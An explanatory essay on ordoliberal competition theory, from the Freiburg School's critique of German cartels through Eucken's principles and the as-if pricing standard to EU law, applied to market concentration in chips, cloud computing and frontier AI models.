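# Ordoliberal competition policy and market concentration in frontier AI

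## What is ordoliberalism, and what is concentrated in AI?

Ordoliberalism is a German school of economic and legal thought. It holds that the state should set and enforce the rules of a competitive market and break up or supervise private economic power, but should not direct what the market produces. The name comes from the Latin *ordo*, order, which is also the title of the yearbook the school founded in 1948. The school's founders, the economist Walter Eucken (1891–1950) and the jurists Franz Böhm (1895–1977) and Hans Großmann-Doerth (1894–1944), taught at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. Historians call their circle the Freiburg School.

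Ordoliberalism's founders were thinking of German heavy industry, such as coal and steel. Today a few firms supply the chips, cloud computing and most capable models that AI depends on, and it is an open question whether the doctrine offers a coherent approach to them.

### The cartel problem

A cartel is an agreement among independent firms to restrict competition, for example by fixing prices, setting output quotas or dividing up territories. Cartels are illegal almost everywhere now, but between the world wars governments, the League of Nations, industrialists and many socialists supported them as a way to steady markets and keep the peace. *Monopoly Menace* (Hewitt, 2024) puts the number of international cartels at 40 in 1896, 114 in 1914 and 1,100 to 1,200 between 1927 and 1939, when they regulated nearly half of world trade.

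German courts not only tolerated cartels but enforced their agreements. On 4 February 1897 the Reichsgericht, the highest civil court of the German Empire, ruled for an association of Saxon wood-pulp manufacturers that had sued a member for the contractual penalty after he sold pulp outside its common sales office. From then on, a cartel could sue a member who broke its agreement, like any other party to a contract. Marburg (1964), in *Government and Business in Germany*, notes that German courts also enforced agreements to boycott, and finds a marked contrast with the United States, where the Sherman Act of 1890 had outlawed combinations in restraint of trade.

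Cartels multiplied under these conditions, although nobody knows exactly how much. Marburg cites an official inquiry that found 385 early in the twentieth century, an industry federation's tally of 1,500 in 1923 and a government count of 3,000 in 1925. He also notes that the economist Hermann Levy doubted whether such statistics should include an agreement on room prices among Black Forest hotels. Shares of output are a better measure of the cartels' importance. According to Remington (2022), in *Ordoliberalism Revisited*, cartels controlled all of Germany's coal production and 90 per cent of its steel.

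The Weimar Republic passed a cartel law in 1923 that historians usually count as Europe's first competition statute. It created a special Cartel Court and provided remedies against abuse, but it did not prohibit cartels as such. After the crash of 1929, policy shifted from tolerating cartels to requiring them. Hewitt finds that governments across the political spectrum, from liberal Britain to fascist Italy, ordered firms into cartels in the hope of ending the Depression, and the Nazi government forced all big German businesses to join them.

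Böhm saw the weakness of the 1923 approach while working in the ministry that dealt with cartels. He and Eucken concluded that the state should prevent concentrations of power from arising, and this has remained the core of the doctrine. As Remington explains, Eucken thought "abuse" too vague a term to police, and he expected large firms to acquire political influence long before any regulator caught up with them. In Eucken's view, a cartel frees producers from the discipline of customers who can go elsewhere, and it also compromises the government. He wrote that the state encourages private power through its patent, trade and tax policy, then becomes partly dependent on that power. Großmann-Doerth made a related complaint in his 1933 inaugural lecture about what he called the self-created law of the business community, the standard conditions of sale with which firms restrained competition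 while the state did not intervene.

The three men set out their programme in "Our Task", the joint introduction to a series of books. English readers know it as the Ordo Manifesto of 1936, although the first volume of the series is dated 1937. They complained that lawyers and economists had lost their influence on the fundamental decisions of economic life, and blamed Gustav von Schmoller's Historical School, which they thought had left German policy without principles. They wanted every practical question of law and economic policy to be "keyed to the idea of the economic constitution", a phrase that Vanberg (2004), in *The Freiburg School*, treats as their guiding principle. They used "economic constitution" to mean the whole body of rules under which an economy runs, including areas such as bankruptcy, labour and property law that few people connect with competition.

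Crane (2020), in *Fascism and Monopoly*, supports the political half of their lesson, arguing that the extreme economic concentration of the Weimar years helped Hitler to seize and consolidate power. But he also notes that modern antitrust law would forbid most of the conduct that produced this concentration, so he doubts that democracies need much stronger enforcement today. His second point makes it harder to apply the Weimar lesson directly to AI, where firms have grown mainly through investment, technical leads and partnerships rather than price-fixing. Ordoliberals would reply that power matters more than how a firm gained it, because a firm on which everyone depends can put pressure on a government even if it grew lawfully.

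### Setting rules and steering results

Ordoliberalism's central distinction is between two kinds of state action. Ordering policy (*Ordnungspolitik*) sets and enforces the general rules of the market, while process policy (*Prozesspolitik*) intervenes in prices, quantities or the choice of winners.

Match production illustrates the difference between ordering policy and process policy. A state engages in ordering policy if it bans matches made with phosphorus because they poison people, or permits them only under certain precautions. The rule binds every manufacturer equally, and no official decides who makes matches, how many, or at what price. A ministry engages in process policy if it fixes the price of a box or allots each factory a quota. The phosphorus example comes from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who later took over Eucken's old chair at Freiburg. Vanberg uses it to point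 out that a general rule may still be a bad one. Such a rule is compatible with a market, but legislators have to weigh its costs against its benefits in each case.

Böhm compared ordering policy to maintaining a highly cultivated park, which needs constant attention even though the plants grow on their own. Eucken framed the issue as the quality of state intervention rather than its quantity, so an ordoliberal state may well be very active.

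The objection to process policy is partly that one intervention tends to lead to another. Eucken's example was the German plan of 1934 for the central allocation of foreign currency. He argued that once officials were deciding which firms could buy abroad, they soon had to allocate labour centrally as well, which nobody had foreseen when the plan began. He gave this example in April 1947 at the founding meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society, an international association of liberal scholars. *Walter Eucken on Competitive Order at the Founding Meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society* (Kolev and Horn, 2022) contains the first English translation of his remarks.

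### Between laissez-faire and central planning

At the same meeting Eucken contrasted the competitive order he favored with central planning and what he called a free economy. Under central planning, the state determines the economic order and also tries to direct daily business. In a free economy, the state attends to the order only at certain points, and people may use their freedom to destroy freedom. Under a competitive order, the state takes a close interest in how markets are ordered but leaves the economic process free.

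In 1949 Eucken clashed with Ludwig von Mises, the leading advocate of the laissez-faire "unhampered market", over monopoly and what the law should do about it. The clearest statement of Mises's side comes from his follower Murray Rothbard, who held that a cartel is simply a voluntary contract among producers. On this view a cartel is as legitimate as a sale, and a state that bans it in the name of consumers arbitrarily ranks the freedom of buyers above that of sellers. The Freiburg answer, in Vanberg's account, is that the whole community chooses the rules of the market, and individual players cannot use private contracts to exempt themselves from them, because freedom of contract does not include a right to take that freedom away from others. James Buchanan, an American economist with strong libertarian sympathies, sided with Freiburg on this point.

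In a second dispute, which is harder to settle, critics of the Freiburg School argue that its founders exaggerated how often monopolies arise spontaneously and underestimated how often governments create them. Vanberg concedes that the founders' picture of laissez-faire may have been too simple, but notes that Eucken and Böhm knew that legal privileges lie behind much private power.

Eucken could point to occupied Germany, where he lived, as evidence against central planning. The Allies were introducing anti-trust laws there, but central offices still allocated iron, coal, leather and cement, so dissolving a cartel changed little. The executives who had managed the old cartels now ran the state monopolies. Where monopoly was technically unavoidable, as in electricity, he thought state ownership was the worst solution, because a finance minister could charge monopoly prices on behalf of the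 taxpayer with a clear conscience. He preferred strict state control.

The wider ordoliberal family also includes Wilhelm Röpke and Alexander Rüstow, who did not belong to the Freiburg School. They were more willing than its founders to judge an economy by its social results, and the economist Alfred Müller-Armack was more willing still. The Freiburg founders considered a market without privileges already an ethical order. They accepted a minimum income for people who cannot earn a living, but rejected subsidies for particular industries. Müller-Armack saw the market as a technical instrument that produces wealth but needs social policy to make it good. He coined the term "social market economy" for this combination, which became West Germany's model and the Freiburg School's main political offshoot. The Walter Eucken Institut's *Walter Eucken and the Freiburg School of Ordoliberalism* presents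 the Freiburg approach as the basis of the policy of Ludwig Erhard, the country's economics minister. An institute named after Eucken might be expected to take this view. Vanberg, who writes from the same institute, is more guarded. He credits Freiburg with a major part of the theory, but finds the concept of a social market economy closer to Müller-Armack, Röpke and Rüstow.

German professors had help in defeating the cartels. American occupation officials broke up the chemical combine I.G. Farben, though Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, considers this their only major success. Hewitt finds that ordoliberal criticism remained marginal until the war discredited cartels by associating them with the Third Reich. The reversal was complete by 1957, when West Germany adopted its law against restraints of competition and six countries signed the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty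 of what is now the European Union (EU).

### What the AI industry consists of

An AI product reaches its user through a chain of suppliers, commonly described as layers because each depends on the one below.

Chips form the bottom layer. Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numerical values, called parameters, by running huge amounts of data through them, which takes thousands of specialised processors working in parallel. Companies such as Nvidia design these processors, and contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them. The manufacturers need lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the finest circuits. This layer also includes software, because programmers write their code for a particular family of chips and moving it to another takes work.

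Cloud providers buy the chips, house them in data centres and rent out their processing power, which the industry calls compute. The best-known are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A developer needs compute to train a model and again every time someone uses it.

The next layer is the models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability in existence, and firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them. Most of these developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the parameters, and anyone with enough compute can run and modify these open-weight models. The layer above is applications, such as chat assistants, programming tools or software that drafts a hospital's letters. Their makers often own no model and pay for each use of someone else's.

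A market is concentrated when a few firms account for most of its sales. In AI, this can happen at several connected layers at once. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, builds frontier models and sells applications. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three rent compute to the companies they part-own. An application maker may therefore buy both its model and its cloud computing from a single firm that also competes with it.

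### The legal tools, and why the question arises now

EU competition law has three main tools for dealing with private economic power. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between firms that restrict competition, unless consumers share the benefits. Article 102 bans firms from abusing a dominant position, meaning one that lets them act largely independently of rivals and customers. Merger control requires firms to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of large mergers and acquisitions, and the Commission can prohibit those that would significantly impede competition.

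If Eucken was right, these tools leave a gap. Article 101 would have applied to the wood-pulp manufacturers. Article 102 applies only once a dominant firm commits an abuse, which Eucken considered too late. Merger control applies earlier, but only when a firm grows by acquisition. A company that becomes indispensable through its own investment breaks no rule by doing so. Partly for this reason, the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022. It imposes fixed duties and bans on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers, without requiring proof of abuse.

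The question of whether ordoliberalism offers a coherent approach to AI is pressing now because much of its advice concerns timing. If the state should act before power forms, it matters that models and applications are young markets, while chip firms have had longer to entrench their positions. The United States and the EU already subsidise chip factories, and the United States also restricts exports of advanced chips. An ordoliberal would class the subsidies as process policy and would ask whether officials can police the market fairly while also choosing which firms to support.

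Competition in frontier AI may also create safety risks that breaking up the coal cartels did not. Splitting a coal syndicate into ten firms made coal cheaper, and at worst some of the firms failed. If a frontier model can help users attack computer networks or design dangerous pathogens, having ten developers creates ten places where safeguards can fail, and competition may shorten the time each developer spends on testing. Some people who put safety first would therefore prefer a few developers under close state supervision. Eucken's warning applies directly to that arrangement, since the government would come to depend on the firms it had chosen to protect.

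## What makes up a competitive order, and where do ordoliberals disagree?

A competitive order is the set of legal and economic rules under which no firm or group can control a market. Eucken set out what those rules would have to contain in a 1949 article, available in English as *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation* (Eucken, 2006). He did so at greater length in *Principles of Economic Policy*, published in 1952, two years after he died.

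Eucken held that only three things can steer an industrial economy: state planners, organised groups or competition. John Maynard Keynes had suggested in 1926 that semi-autonomous bodies, acting only for the public good as they understood it, might run parts of the economy. Eucken answered that such bodies serve their own members. When mine owners and miners, or steel makers and their customers, each form a group, the usual result is embargoes, lockouts and strikes, until the state steps in to settle the dispute. Including workers in management did not help. Under a German law of 1919, miners' representatives joined the management of the compulsory coal syndicate, but miners often supported higher coal prices in return for higher wages.

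### The constitutive principles

Eucken's 1952 book sets out eleven principles. Seven constitutive principles create a competitive order, and four regulating principles correct it once it exists. *Walter Eucken's Principles of Economic Policy Today* (van Suntum, Böhm et al., 2011) lists them briefly. This Böhm is the present-day economist Tobias Böhm, not the jurist Franz Böhm.

All the other principles serve a working price system under complete competition. Competition is complete, in Eucken's sense, when buyers and sellers plan around a price that none of them can set. A wheat farmer, for example, ignores his own harvest's effect on the wheat price because the effect is too small to matter. Prices formed this way reflect how scarce things are, and so draw labour and materials to where people want them. A monopolist's price is misleading because holding back output or destroying stocks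 makes goods look scarcer than they are.

Eucken gave officials two tests for recognising complete competition in practice. The first was to ask a company why it charges the price it does. If a machine maker answers that it charges 500 marks because such machines sell for that much, it faces competition. The second was to look for behaviour that competition would make impossible. If raw silk becomes much cheaper and a company does not lower the price of its silk goods, it probably has some monopoly power.

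This principle forbids general price freezes, subsidies, the rationing of foreign currency and state-imposed monopolies. It also covers less obvious measures, such as taxes that reward concentration, which Eucken opposed. Germany's turnover tax, for example, fell on every sale from one firm to another, so a firm that bought up its suppliers paid less of it.

Prices can reflect scarcity only if money keeps its value, so Eucken gave monetary policy priority over other economic policy. Banks create money when they lend, and the money disappears when borrowers repay. The money supply therefore grows in booms and shrinks in slumps, and prices change for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Eucken wanted banks to hold reserves equal to their deposits, and he wanted the currency tied to a bundle of commodities. Under this principle, a government may not inflate the currency, even to create jobs.

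The principle of open markets bears most directly on concentration. Under it, the state may not keep newcomers out through import bans, prohibitive tariffs, investment bans or licences granted only if an official thinks the trade needs another supplier. Nor may firms keep them out through boycotts, exclusive contracts, loyalty rebates (discounts for customers who buy only or mainly from one seller) or prices set low to ruin a rival. Eucken conceded that firms can compete inside a closed market. But closure makes it easier for them to form a monopoly, and it distorts neighbouring markets. If a government forbids new machine-tool factories, the existing ones may compete hard, but capital and steel that would have gone into machine tools go elsewhere, and machine tools stay too scarce.

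Eucken worried more about patents than about moderate tariffs. Rivals can work around most patents, but not around a master patent such as Telefunken's on radio tubes. Patents also held cartels together, because members exchanged licences and a firm that left could lose its rights to the others' inventions. He considered replacing the exclusive right with a duty to license every serious applicant for a reasonable fee, with the patent office setting the terms if the parties could not agree.

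Private property, freedom of contract and liability appear in any liberal programme, but Eucken attached conditions to them. He valued private property because it disperses power, so he supported it only where competition checks the owner. Freedom of contract does not extend to cartels, a point also at issue in the dispute with Mises. Liability means that whoever makes a decision bears the losses if it fails. Eucken wanted majority shareholders to be fully liable for their company's debts, because otherwise a parent company can control a subsidiary, take its profits and leave the losses to its creditors. The principle also counts against state rescues of failing banks, and Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, argues that the 2008 financial crisis would probably have been milder if governments had respected it.

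The remaining constitutive principle, constancy of economic policy, requires governments to keep rules stable, because investors will not commit money long term under rules they cannot predict.

Eucken regarded the principles as a single system. Strict liability does little good if inflation wipes out debts, and freedom of contract in a closed market lets the incumbent dictate terms to customers. Van Suntum and colleagues agree that his model economy requires all of the principles, but they are less strict about some of them. Without limited liability, they argue, smaller firms would presumably never have made the huge investments that modern industry needs. The system is hard to test because no country has adopted all the principles, so an ordoliberal can always blame a bad result on the missing ones.

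### The regulating principles

Eucken expected even a complete competitive order to have defects, and he proposed four regulating principles to deal with them: monopoly control, income policy, correction of external harms, and correction of abnormal supply.

Income policy concerns how income is distributed. Competition directs production towards people who can pay, so an economy may produce luxuries while poorer households lack necessities. Eucken therefore accepted a progressive income tax. According to van Suntum and colleagues, modern ordoliberals reject the alternative of minimum or maximum prices, because such limits distort prices and also help people who are not in need.

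External harms fall on others and never appear in the producer's own accounts. Eucken's example was the destruction of forests in North America, where loggers could record a profit while ruining the land. Here the state may restrict what firms do, and most rules on pollution and product safety are restrictions of this kind. Many later ordoliberals prefer taxes or tradable permits to bans, because officials rarely know which firm can reduce the harm most cheaply.

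The principle on abnormal supply concerns labour. People usually offer less of something when its price falls, but poor households may offer more labour when wages fall, working longer hours and sending their children to work to keep up their income. The additional labour pushes wages down further. Eucken proposed limiting the working day and protecting women and children, with minimum wages if these measures did not stop the decline.

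### Prevent, dissolve, supervise

Eucken thought governments should start by preventing monopolies, instead of trying to restrain them after they had formed. In his view, the German state had passed laws that encouraged private power for decades, then asked a few officials to restrain firms that had more influence in the ministries than the officials did. He supported a ban on cartels, but gave more weight to removing the tariffs, patents and taxes that helped monopolies form.

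Eucken thought an independent monopoly office should dissolve any monopoly in a market that several firms could supply. The state should supervise only monopolies made unavoidable by what he called genuine cost advantages. Examples are the local gas supplier, and a factory for precision scales or slide rules if a single plant of efficient size can supply the whole market. He expected few such monopolies in a competitive order, so he thought a state that had failed to supervise hundreds of cartels could supervise these successfully.

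Eucken wanted the monopoly office to answer only to the law. He wanted it kept out of the economics ministry, where interested parties could pressure it, and he considered it as indispensable as a supreme court. Whether any real state can maintain an office that neutral is a serious doubt about the whole doctrine. Having small rivals would not exempt a dominant firm from supervision. For example, if one large factory dominated the national supply of spiral springs, the office would supervise it no matter how many workshops also made springs.

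The office applies the as-if standard, developed by Eucken's student Leonhard Miksch in the 1930s, which requires a monopolist to behave as if it faced complete competition. Its conditions of sale may not be worse for the customer than the general law provides. It may not use boycotts, loyalty rebates or predatory prices. It must serve every customer, since under competition a customer it turned away would go to another seller, and it must charge everyone the same price for the same goods. That price must balance supply and demand, so that no rationing is needed, and must equal marginal cost, the cost of the last unit produced. The office also revises the price from time to time. If the firm has neglected possible improvements, the office may set the price so low that the firm makes a loss, as competitors would have done.

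Ordoliberals already disagreed about markets with a handful of sellers. Miksch wanted the state to supervise these too, under a regime he called tied competition. Others thought this would ask too much of the state, and Eucken supported their view with an example. In it, the state dissolves a cement cartel and its seven members become independent. None of them has much reason to ruin the others, because predatory prices and boycotts are illegal and the monopoly office would supervise the winner. But the office would also supervise a firm that won the whole market with better cement, so the threat of supervision discourages firms from winning by merit.

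### The as-if price in numbers

Suppose a monopolist sells a product that costs 20 per unit to make, and customers buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q. The firm's profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is greatest when it sells 40 units. It therefore charges 60 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. Under complete competition, rivals undercut each other until the price reaches 20 and customers buy 80 units.

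The as-if standard clearly requires the firm to charge 20 here. Customers gain 2,400, measured as the increase in the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. The firm loses 1,600, so the net gain is 800.

Suppose the firm also has a fixed cost of 1,000, for a plant or for research, which it pays however much it sells. At a price of 20 it loses the whole 1,000. The lowest price that covers its costs solves (P − 20) × (100 − P) = 1,000, which gives P = 60 − √600, or about 35.5.

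| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit before fixed cost | Profit after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equals marginal cost | 20 | 80 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Lowest price that covers all costs | 35.5 | 64.5 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two equal rivals, each adjusting its output to the other's | 46.7 | 53.3 in total | 711 each | −289 each |
| Monopoly | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 600 |

It is no longer clear what "as if" requires. At a price of 20, the firm goes bankrupt unless taxpayers cover the loss, and an ordoliberal would class that subsidy as process policy. At 35.5 the firm survives, but the price is well above marginal cost. The office cannot copy the result of real competition either, because two rivals would both lose money until one gave up, and the survivor could then charge 60. Yet Eucken defined unavoidable monopolies as markets where several firms could not cover their costs. His pricing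 rule works for them only if marginal cost rises steeply as a plant nears capacity. A price equal to the cost of the last unit is then higher than the cost of earlier units, and the difference can pay for the plant. The rule does not work where each additional unit costs no more than the one before.

Research makes the problem worse because some projects fail. Suppose the firm has to spend the 1,000 before it knows whether its product will work. If four projects in five succeed, each success has to earn 1,250 to cover the failures too, and the lowest price that earns this is 41.3. If only five in eight succeed, each success has to earn 1,600, which takes the full monopoly price of 60. So a price of 60 may be an abuse or may barely recover the firm's costs, depending on the success rate, which the office has to estimate from the firm's own account of its failures.

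Eucken knew that managers give unreliable figures and wanted strict checks. Van Suntum and colleagues add that a price equal to unit cost proves little, because a firm can inflate its costs. In the example, a firm may charge 42.7 if it persuades the office that its fixed cost is 1,300 instead of 1,000.

In *Walter Eucken and Ordoliberalism*, the Linklaters lawyers Ahlborn and Grave (2006) object that the standard sacrifices innovation for low prices now, because firms take risks in the hope of gaining temporary market power. Eucken's proposal partly meets this objection, since his office would keep pressing the monopolist to cut costs. But an official can only order a drug company to make a known medicine more cheaply, not to invent the next one. Miksch himself later abandoned the standard, as Stones (2024) recounts in *Antitrust Schools of Thought*, and ordoliberals in general dropped it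 in the 1950s.

### Böhm on competition and power

The as-if standard is meant to reproduce the prices competition would bring, but the founders cared at least as much about power. Richter (2012), in *German "Ordnungstheorie" From the Perspective of the New Institutional Economics*, notes that Eucken wanted to minimise market power rather than achieve Pareto efficiency, the state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Richter defines market power as the ability to admit others to a market or shut them out, and to set prices instead of accepting them.

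Franz Böhm developed this side of the doctrine furthest. In a 1933 book he distinguished real competition from the struggle for monopoly, and he later compared real competition to a race in which the runners move in parallel, each trying to be faster and none allowed to trip another. Ordoliberals call this performance competition (*Leistungswettbewerb*), in which firms compete by offering better or cheaper products. Its opposite is impediment competition, in which a firm obstructs its rivals, for example by threatening a supplier who deals with them.

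Böhm's argument about power starts from private law. Citizens in a free society deal with each other as equals, through contracts that either side may refuse. Only the state may give orders, within limits set by a constitution. But a monopolist's customers cannot refuse its terms, so those terms become the kind of self-created law that Großmann-Doerth had complained about. The state could supervise the monopolist, but this gives officials more power and gives the firm a reason to win them over. Competition avoids this problem because nobody has to direct it. In 1961 Böhm called it the "greatest and most brilliant instrument of disempowerment in history", as quoted by Avenir Suisse, since every customer who can go elsewhere takes some power away from the seller.

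In 1947 Böhm drew a radical conclusion from this, demanding a "pitiless de-concentration of the private economy" (quoted in Stones). He was also a prominent member of the group that wrote the 1949 Josten draft, a proposed competition law for West Germany that included significant break-ups but was never enacted.

Competition may not remove political influence, however. Avenir Suisse cites Elon Musk, who had influence with the American president although his company Tesla sells cars in a fiercely competitive market. It concludes that competition law is the wrong tool and recommends rules on lobbying and campaign finance. Musk's case is less simple, since NASA has relied on another of his companies, SpaceX, to carry astronauts, and Eucken feared this kind of state dependence on a private firm. But personal wealth can certainly buy influence without any monopoly, and Böhm's instrument does not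 prevent this.

### Hayek and Hoppmann against complete competition

Hayek shared the Freiburg preference for general rules, but not its use of complete competition as the standard. In a 1968 lecture he described competition as a discovery procedure. Firms compete because nobody yet knows which products customers will want or how cheaply someone could make them. The model of complete competition assumes this knowledge already exists. If every firm already accepted a known price for a known product, firms would no longer do the things people usually call competing, such as undercutting a rival or trying out a new design.

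Hayek's argument also counts against the as-if standard. In the example above, the monopoly office needs to know that a unit costs 20. Hayek would answer that only rivalry can show what a unit has to cost, and that a firm facing competitors might have cut that cost to 12. His proposals, in the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), were modest. He saw no harm in a monopoly earned by serving customers better than anyone else could. He wanted the law to make agreements in restraint of trade unenforceable, and to let firms sue for damages if someone used targeted discrimination to make them conform.

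Ahlborn and Grave cite Wernhard Möschel, a later ordoliberal who defended Eucken by arguing that the Freiburg scholars used the model of perfect competition only to illustrate how markets work, not as a policy goal. This is plausible for much of what Eucken wrote about market forms, but it does not fit his rule for monopoly prices, which makes the model's condition that price equal marginal cost a legal duty.

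Erich Hoppmann, an economist who taught at Freiburg from the late 1960s, built a theory of competition law on Hayek's view. He argued that the law should protect the freedom to compete, including a rival's freedom to try something new and the freedom of customers and suppliers to choose between alternatives. In his theory, the law does this by forbidding particular restraints. It should not aim for a certain number of firms or judge a market by its prices or profits.

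Hoppmann's main opponent was Erhard Kantzenbach, who had argued in 1966 that competition works best in markets with moderately few sellers and that policy should aim for such markets. Hoppmann replied that nobody can know the best number of sellers. He also denied that freedom and prosperity could conflict because, in his view, a good economic result is whatever free competitors produce. His position is consistent, but if no result of free competition can count as bad, judging a market depends entirely on telling a restraint from ordinary success. That is hard to do because any successful product leaves rivals with fewer options.

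### How ordoliberals came to accept large firms

Franz Böhm changed his mind about firm size, and by the mid-1950s he thought that the market, not an administrator's instinct, should determine how large firms become. He still wanted a complete ban on cartels. But by 1961 he doubted that the law could distinguish a would-be monopolist's methods from the fierce competition in which every firm engages, and he was satisfied with any competition that those with economic power could feel. Wilhelm Röpke, who in the 1930s and 1940s had been willing to sacrifice efficiency to break up big business, came to accept a dominant firm as long as its lead was temporary and competitors were free to overtake it.

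Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, Böhm's student and the first president of West Germany's Monopolies Commission, belonged to an even more relaxed generation. In the debates of the 1970s he argued that authorities should judge mergers by their effects, because firms merge mainly to reach an efficient size, and he dismissed a proposed flat ban as "mere protection for the middle classes". Stones reports that Mestmäcker has also complained that ordoliberals are caricatured as wanting to replicate perfect competition, impose as-if prices and break up industry. That is a caricature of the school after about 1955, but Eucken did ask for as-if prices in 1949, and Böhm for break-ups in 1947.

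Some historians think the German competition law of 1957, which supervises dominant firms instead of dissolving them, was a political compromise, and that the ordoliberals lost rather than changed their minds. The evidence Stones collects suggests that Böhm, at least, did change his mind. He argued for supervision while helping to draft the law, because he thought firm size was economically neutral.

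The Chicago School was the group of economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago who persuaded American courts to be more lenient towards large firms. Stones's larger claim is that textbooks, which usually present Freiburg and Chicago as opposites, compare Germans of the 1930s and 1940s with Americans of the 1950s and later. In 1934 Henry Simons, who taught economics at Chicago, called for the "outright dismantling of our gigantic corporations" and thought that few firms needed more than 5 per cent of their market, a more radical position than Eucken's. In 1947 Aaron Director, who later trained the Chicago sceptics, suggested limiting the size of companies by law. Eucken was the first to respond, and he supported Director. By 1950, however, Director trusted new entrants to keep monopolies in check.

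This finding is convincing for the early period, but less so for the later one. Robert Bork, the best-known of Director's followers, wanted antitrust law to serve only consumer welfare, by which he meant efficiency, and the Chicago sceptics doubted that dominant firms could profitably shut out efficient rivals. Ludwig Erhard and Alfred Müller-Armack had also come to value large firms, but they still wanted the state to watch dominant ones for abuse, and Müller-Armack belonged to the German delegation that sought such a rule in the Treaty of Rome. The two schools now agreed more about firm size but still disagreed about how a dominant firm may behave. Böhm's doubts of 1961 put him somewhere between the two schools.

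### Should policy towards Big Tech return to the founders?

Küsters and Oakes (2021), in *Taming Giants*, want competition law to return to the ideas of the first generation of ordoliberals. They see parallels between the cartels of interwar Germany and companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, which control access to many markets. These companies buy promising start-ups before they become rivals, and investors grow reluctant to fund others in related markets, which economists call a "killer zone". Küsters and Oakes also compare the companies' lobbyists to the special interests that, in the founders' view, overran the Weimar state. They recommend structural remedies, which change the firms themselves, for example by breaking them up. They also want more per se rules, which ban a practice without requiring proof of harm in each case.

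One difference weakens the parallel between coal cartels and online marketplaces. When a state dissolves a coal cartel, the mines carry on as before and buyers lose nothing. But breaking up an online marketplace could destroy some of its value, because much of that value comes from having so many buyers and sellers in one place.

Avenir Suisse starts from this difference and prefers Eucken's contemporary Joseph Schumpeter, who saw economic history as a series of monopolies, each displaced by the next innovation. It would not ask Apple to hold back better products to let more firms into its markets. It also wants the state to intervene sparingly in artificial intelligence, and in 2025 it cited Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China as evidence of an open race. It thinks regulators need patience because competition can take longer to weaken technology giants, and it lists fallen leaders such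 as Nokia, Yahoo, Netscape and Skype.

Some of these examples weaken the case for waiting. Microsoft, already an established giant, bought Skype in 2011 and closed it in 2025 in favour of its own product, Teams. Netscape lost the browser market partly because of conduct by Microsoft that an American appeals court found illegal in 2001. Eucken would have called that conduct impediment competition. The list shows that leading technology firms can fall, but if a regulator simply waits, the next leader may be an existing giant.

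### What each camp would do about a dominant innovator

A hypothetical software firm has 70 per cent of its market. It won that share with a better product and spends heavily on research. It charges 60 for a licence that costs 20 to supply, gives a discount to customers who buy only from it, and has bought two promising rivals.

Eucken would first remove the monopoly's supports by making the firm license its patents and forbidding the exclusive discount. Then he would ask whether several firms could cover their costs in this market. If they could, his general rule was to dissolve the monopoly. But he also wrote that a firm which becomes a monopolist by competitive means would come under supervision, and Stones rightly finds him ambiguous here. If several firms could not cover their costs, the monopoly office would set the price, which would raise all the difficulties of the worked example.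 Böhm, on his 1947 view, would break the firm up, and Simons would have gone further. Küsters and Oakes would at least want break-up available as a remedy.

Röpke in his later years, Böhm in 1961 and Mestmäcker would not break up the firm while rivals could still catch up. Mestmäcker would examine the effects of the two acquisitions and count any efficiencies in their favour. Hayek and Hoppmann would not regulate the firm's price. Bork would neither break up the firm nor regulate its price, and Avenir Suisse would wait for the next innovator.

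Much of the disagreement over break-up is about how long the leading firm will stay ahead, which nobody can know in advance. Waiting does little harm if a challenger appears within five years, but a great deal if the firm uses those years to buy its challengers or make the government depend on it. Eucken feared the second outcome more than an official's mistake, while Hayek feared the official's mistake more.

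The camps divide differently over the exclusive discount. Eucken would ban it, and Hoppmann, who would not regulate the price, could condemn it for restricting customers' freedom to choose. Ahlborn and Grave object that harmless firms routinely give loyalty discounts, and that nobody suspects a café of bad motives for offering a free espresso after ten euros of sales.

The café's customers can do without it, but a dominant firm's customers may have to buy from it. Suppose a company needs ten licences and cannot avoid buying seven of them from the dominant firm. At the list price of 60, the seven cost 420. If the company buys all ten from the dominant firm, it gets 10 per cent off every licence and pays 540. The last three licences therefore cost it only 120 more, so a rival has to offer them at 40 each to match a firm that charges 54. A rival that needs 45 per licence to cover its research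 costs cannot make the sale, even if its software is just as good.

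## How much did ordoliberalism shape EU competition law?

In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled, in line with Eucken's view of exclusive discounts, that a dominant firm normally abuses its position if it rewards customers for buying only or mainly from it. Lawyers often cite rulings like this as evidence that EU competition law is ordoliberal. Massarotto (2026), in *Regulating Tech Titans*, argues that ordoliberalism shaped how Europeans think about competition and enforce it, while American antitrust rests on different foundations. Stones describes the usual account of what followed, in which the Commission abandoned ordoliberalism for the Chicago School around 2000.

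Similarity between ordoliberal ideas and EU competition law is weak evidence of influence, because people can reach the same rule for different reasons. Ordoliberals were also changing their views in the 1950s, while German politicians and European negotiators were writing the rules.

### The German statute of 1957

The first attempt to turn the founders' programme into law failed. In July 1949, a group led by Paul Josten, who had once run the cartel department of the economics ministry, finished a draft law to secure performance competition. It would have banned cartels, provided for the break-up of firms with economic power, controlled mergers, and set up an independent monopoly office to supervise any remaining monopolies. Industry attacked the draft, and the government turned to milder bills.

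One of these went to parliament on 13 June 1952 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*, 1952), but parliament did not pass it before the next election. The government tried again on 22 January 1955. The 1955 *Entwurf* sets the changes proposed by the old parliament's committee beside the government's text. The law passed in July 1957.

The Americans also influenced the German statute. Their military government had issued its own law against cartels in February 1947, and in November 1951 the Allies answered a German draft with a counter-draft. *Antitrust auf deutsch* (Murach-Brand 2004) describes the making of the statute as a far-reaching conflict between ideologies. By itself, the ban on cartels is poor evidence of ordoliberal influence, because the Americans, who had long banned cartels at home, also wanted one.

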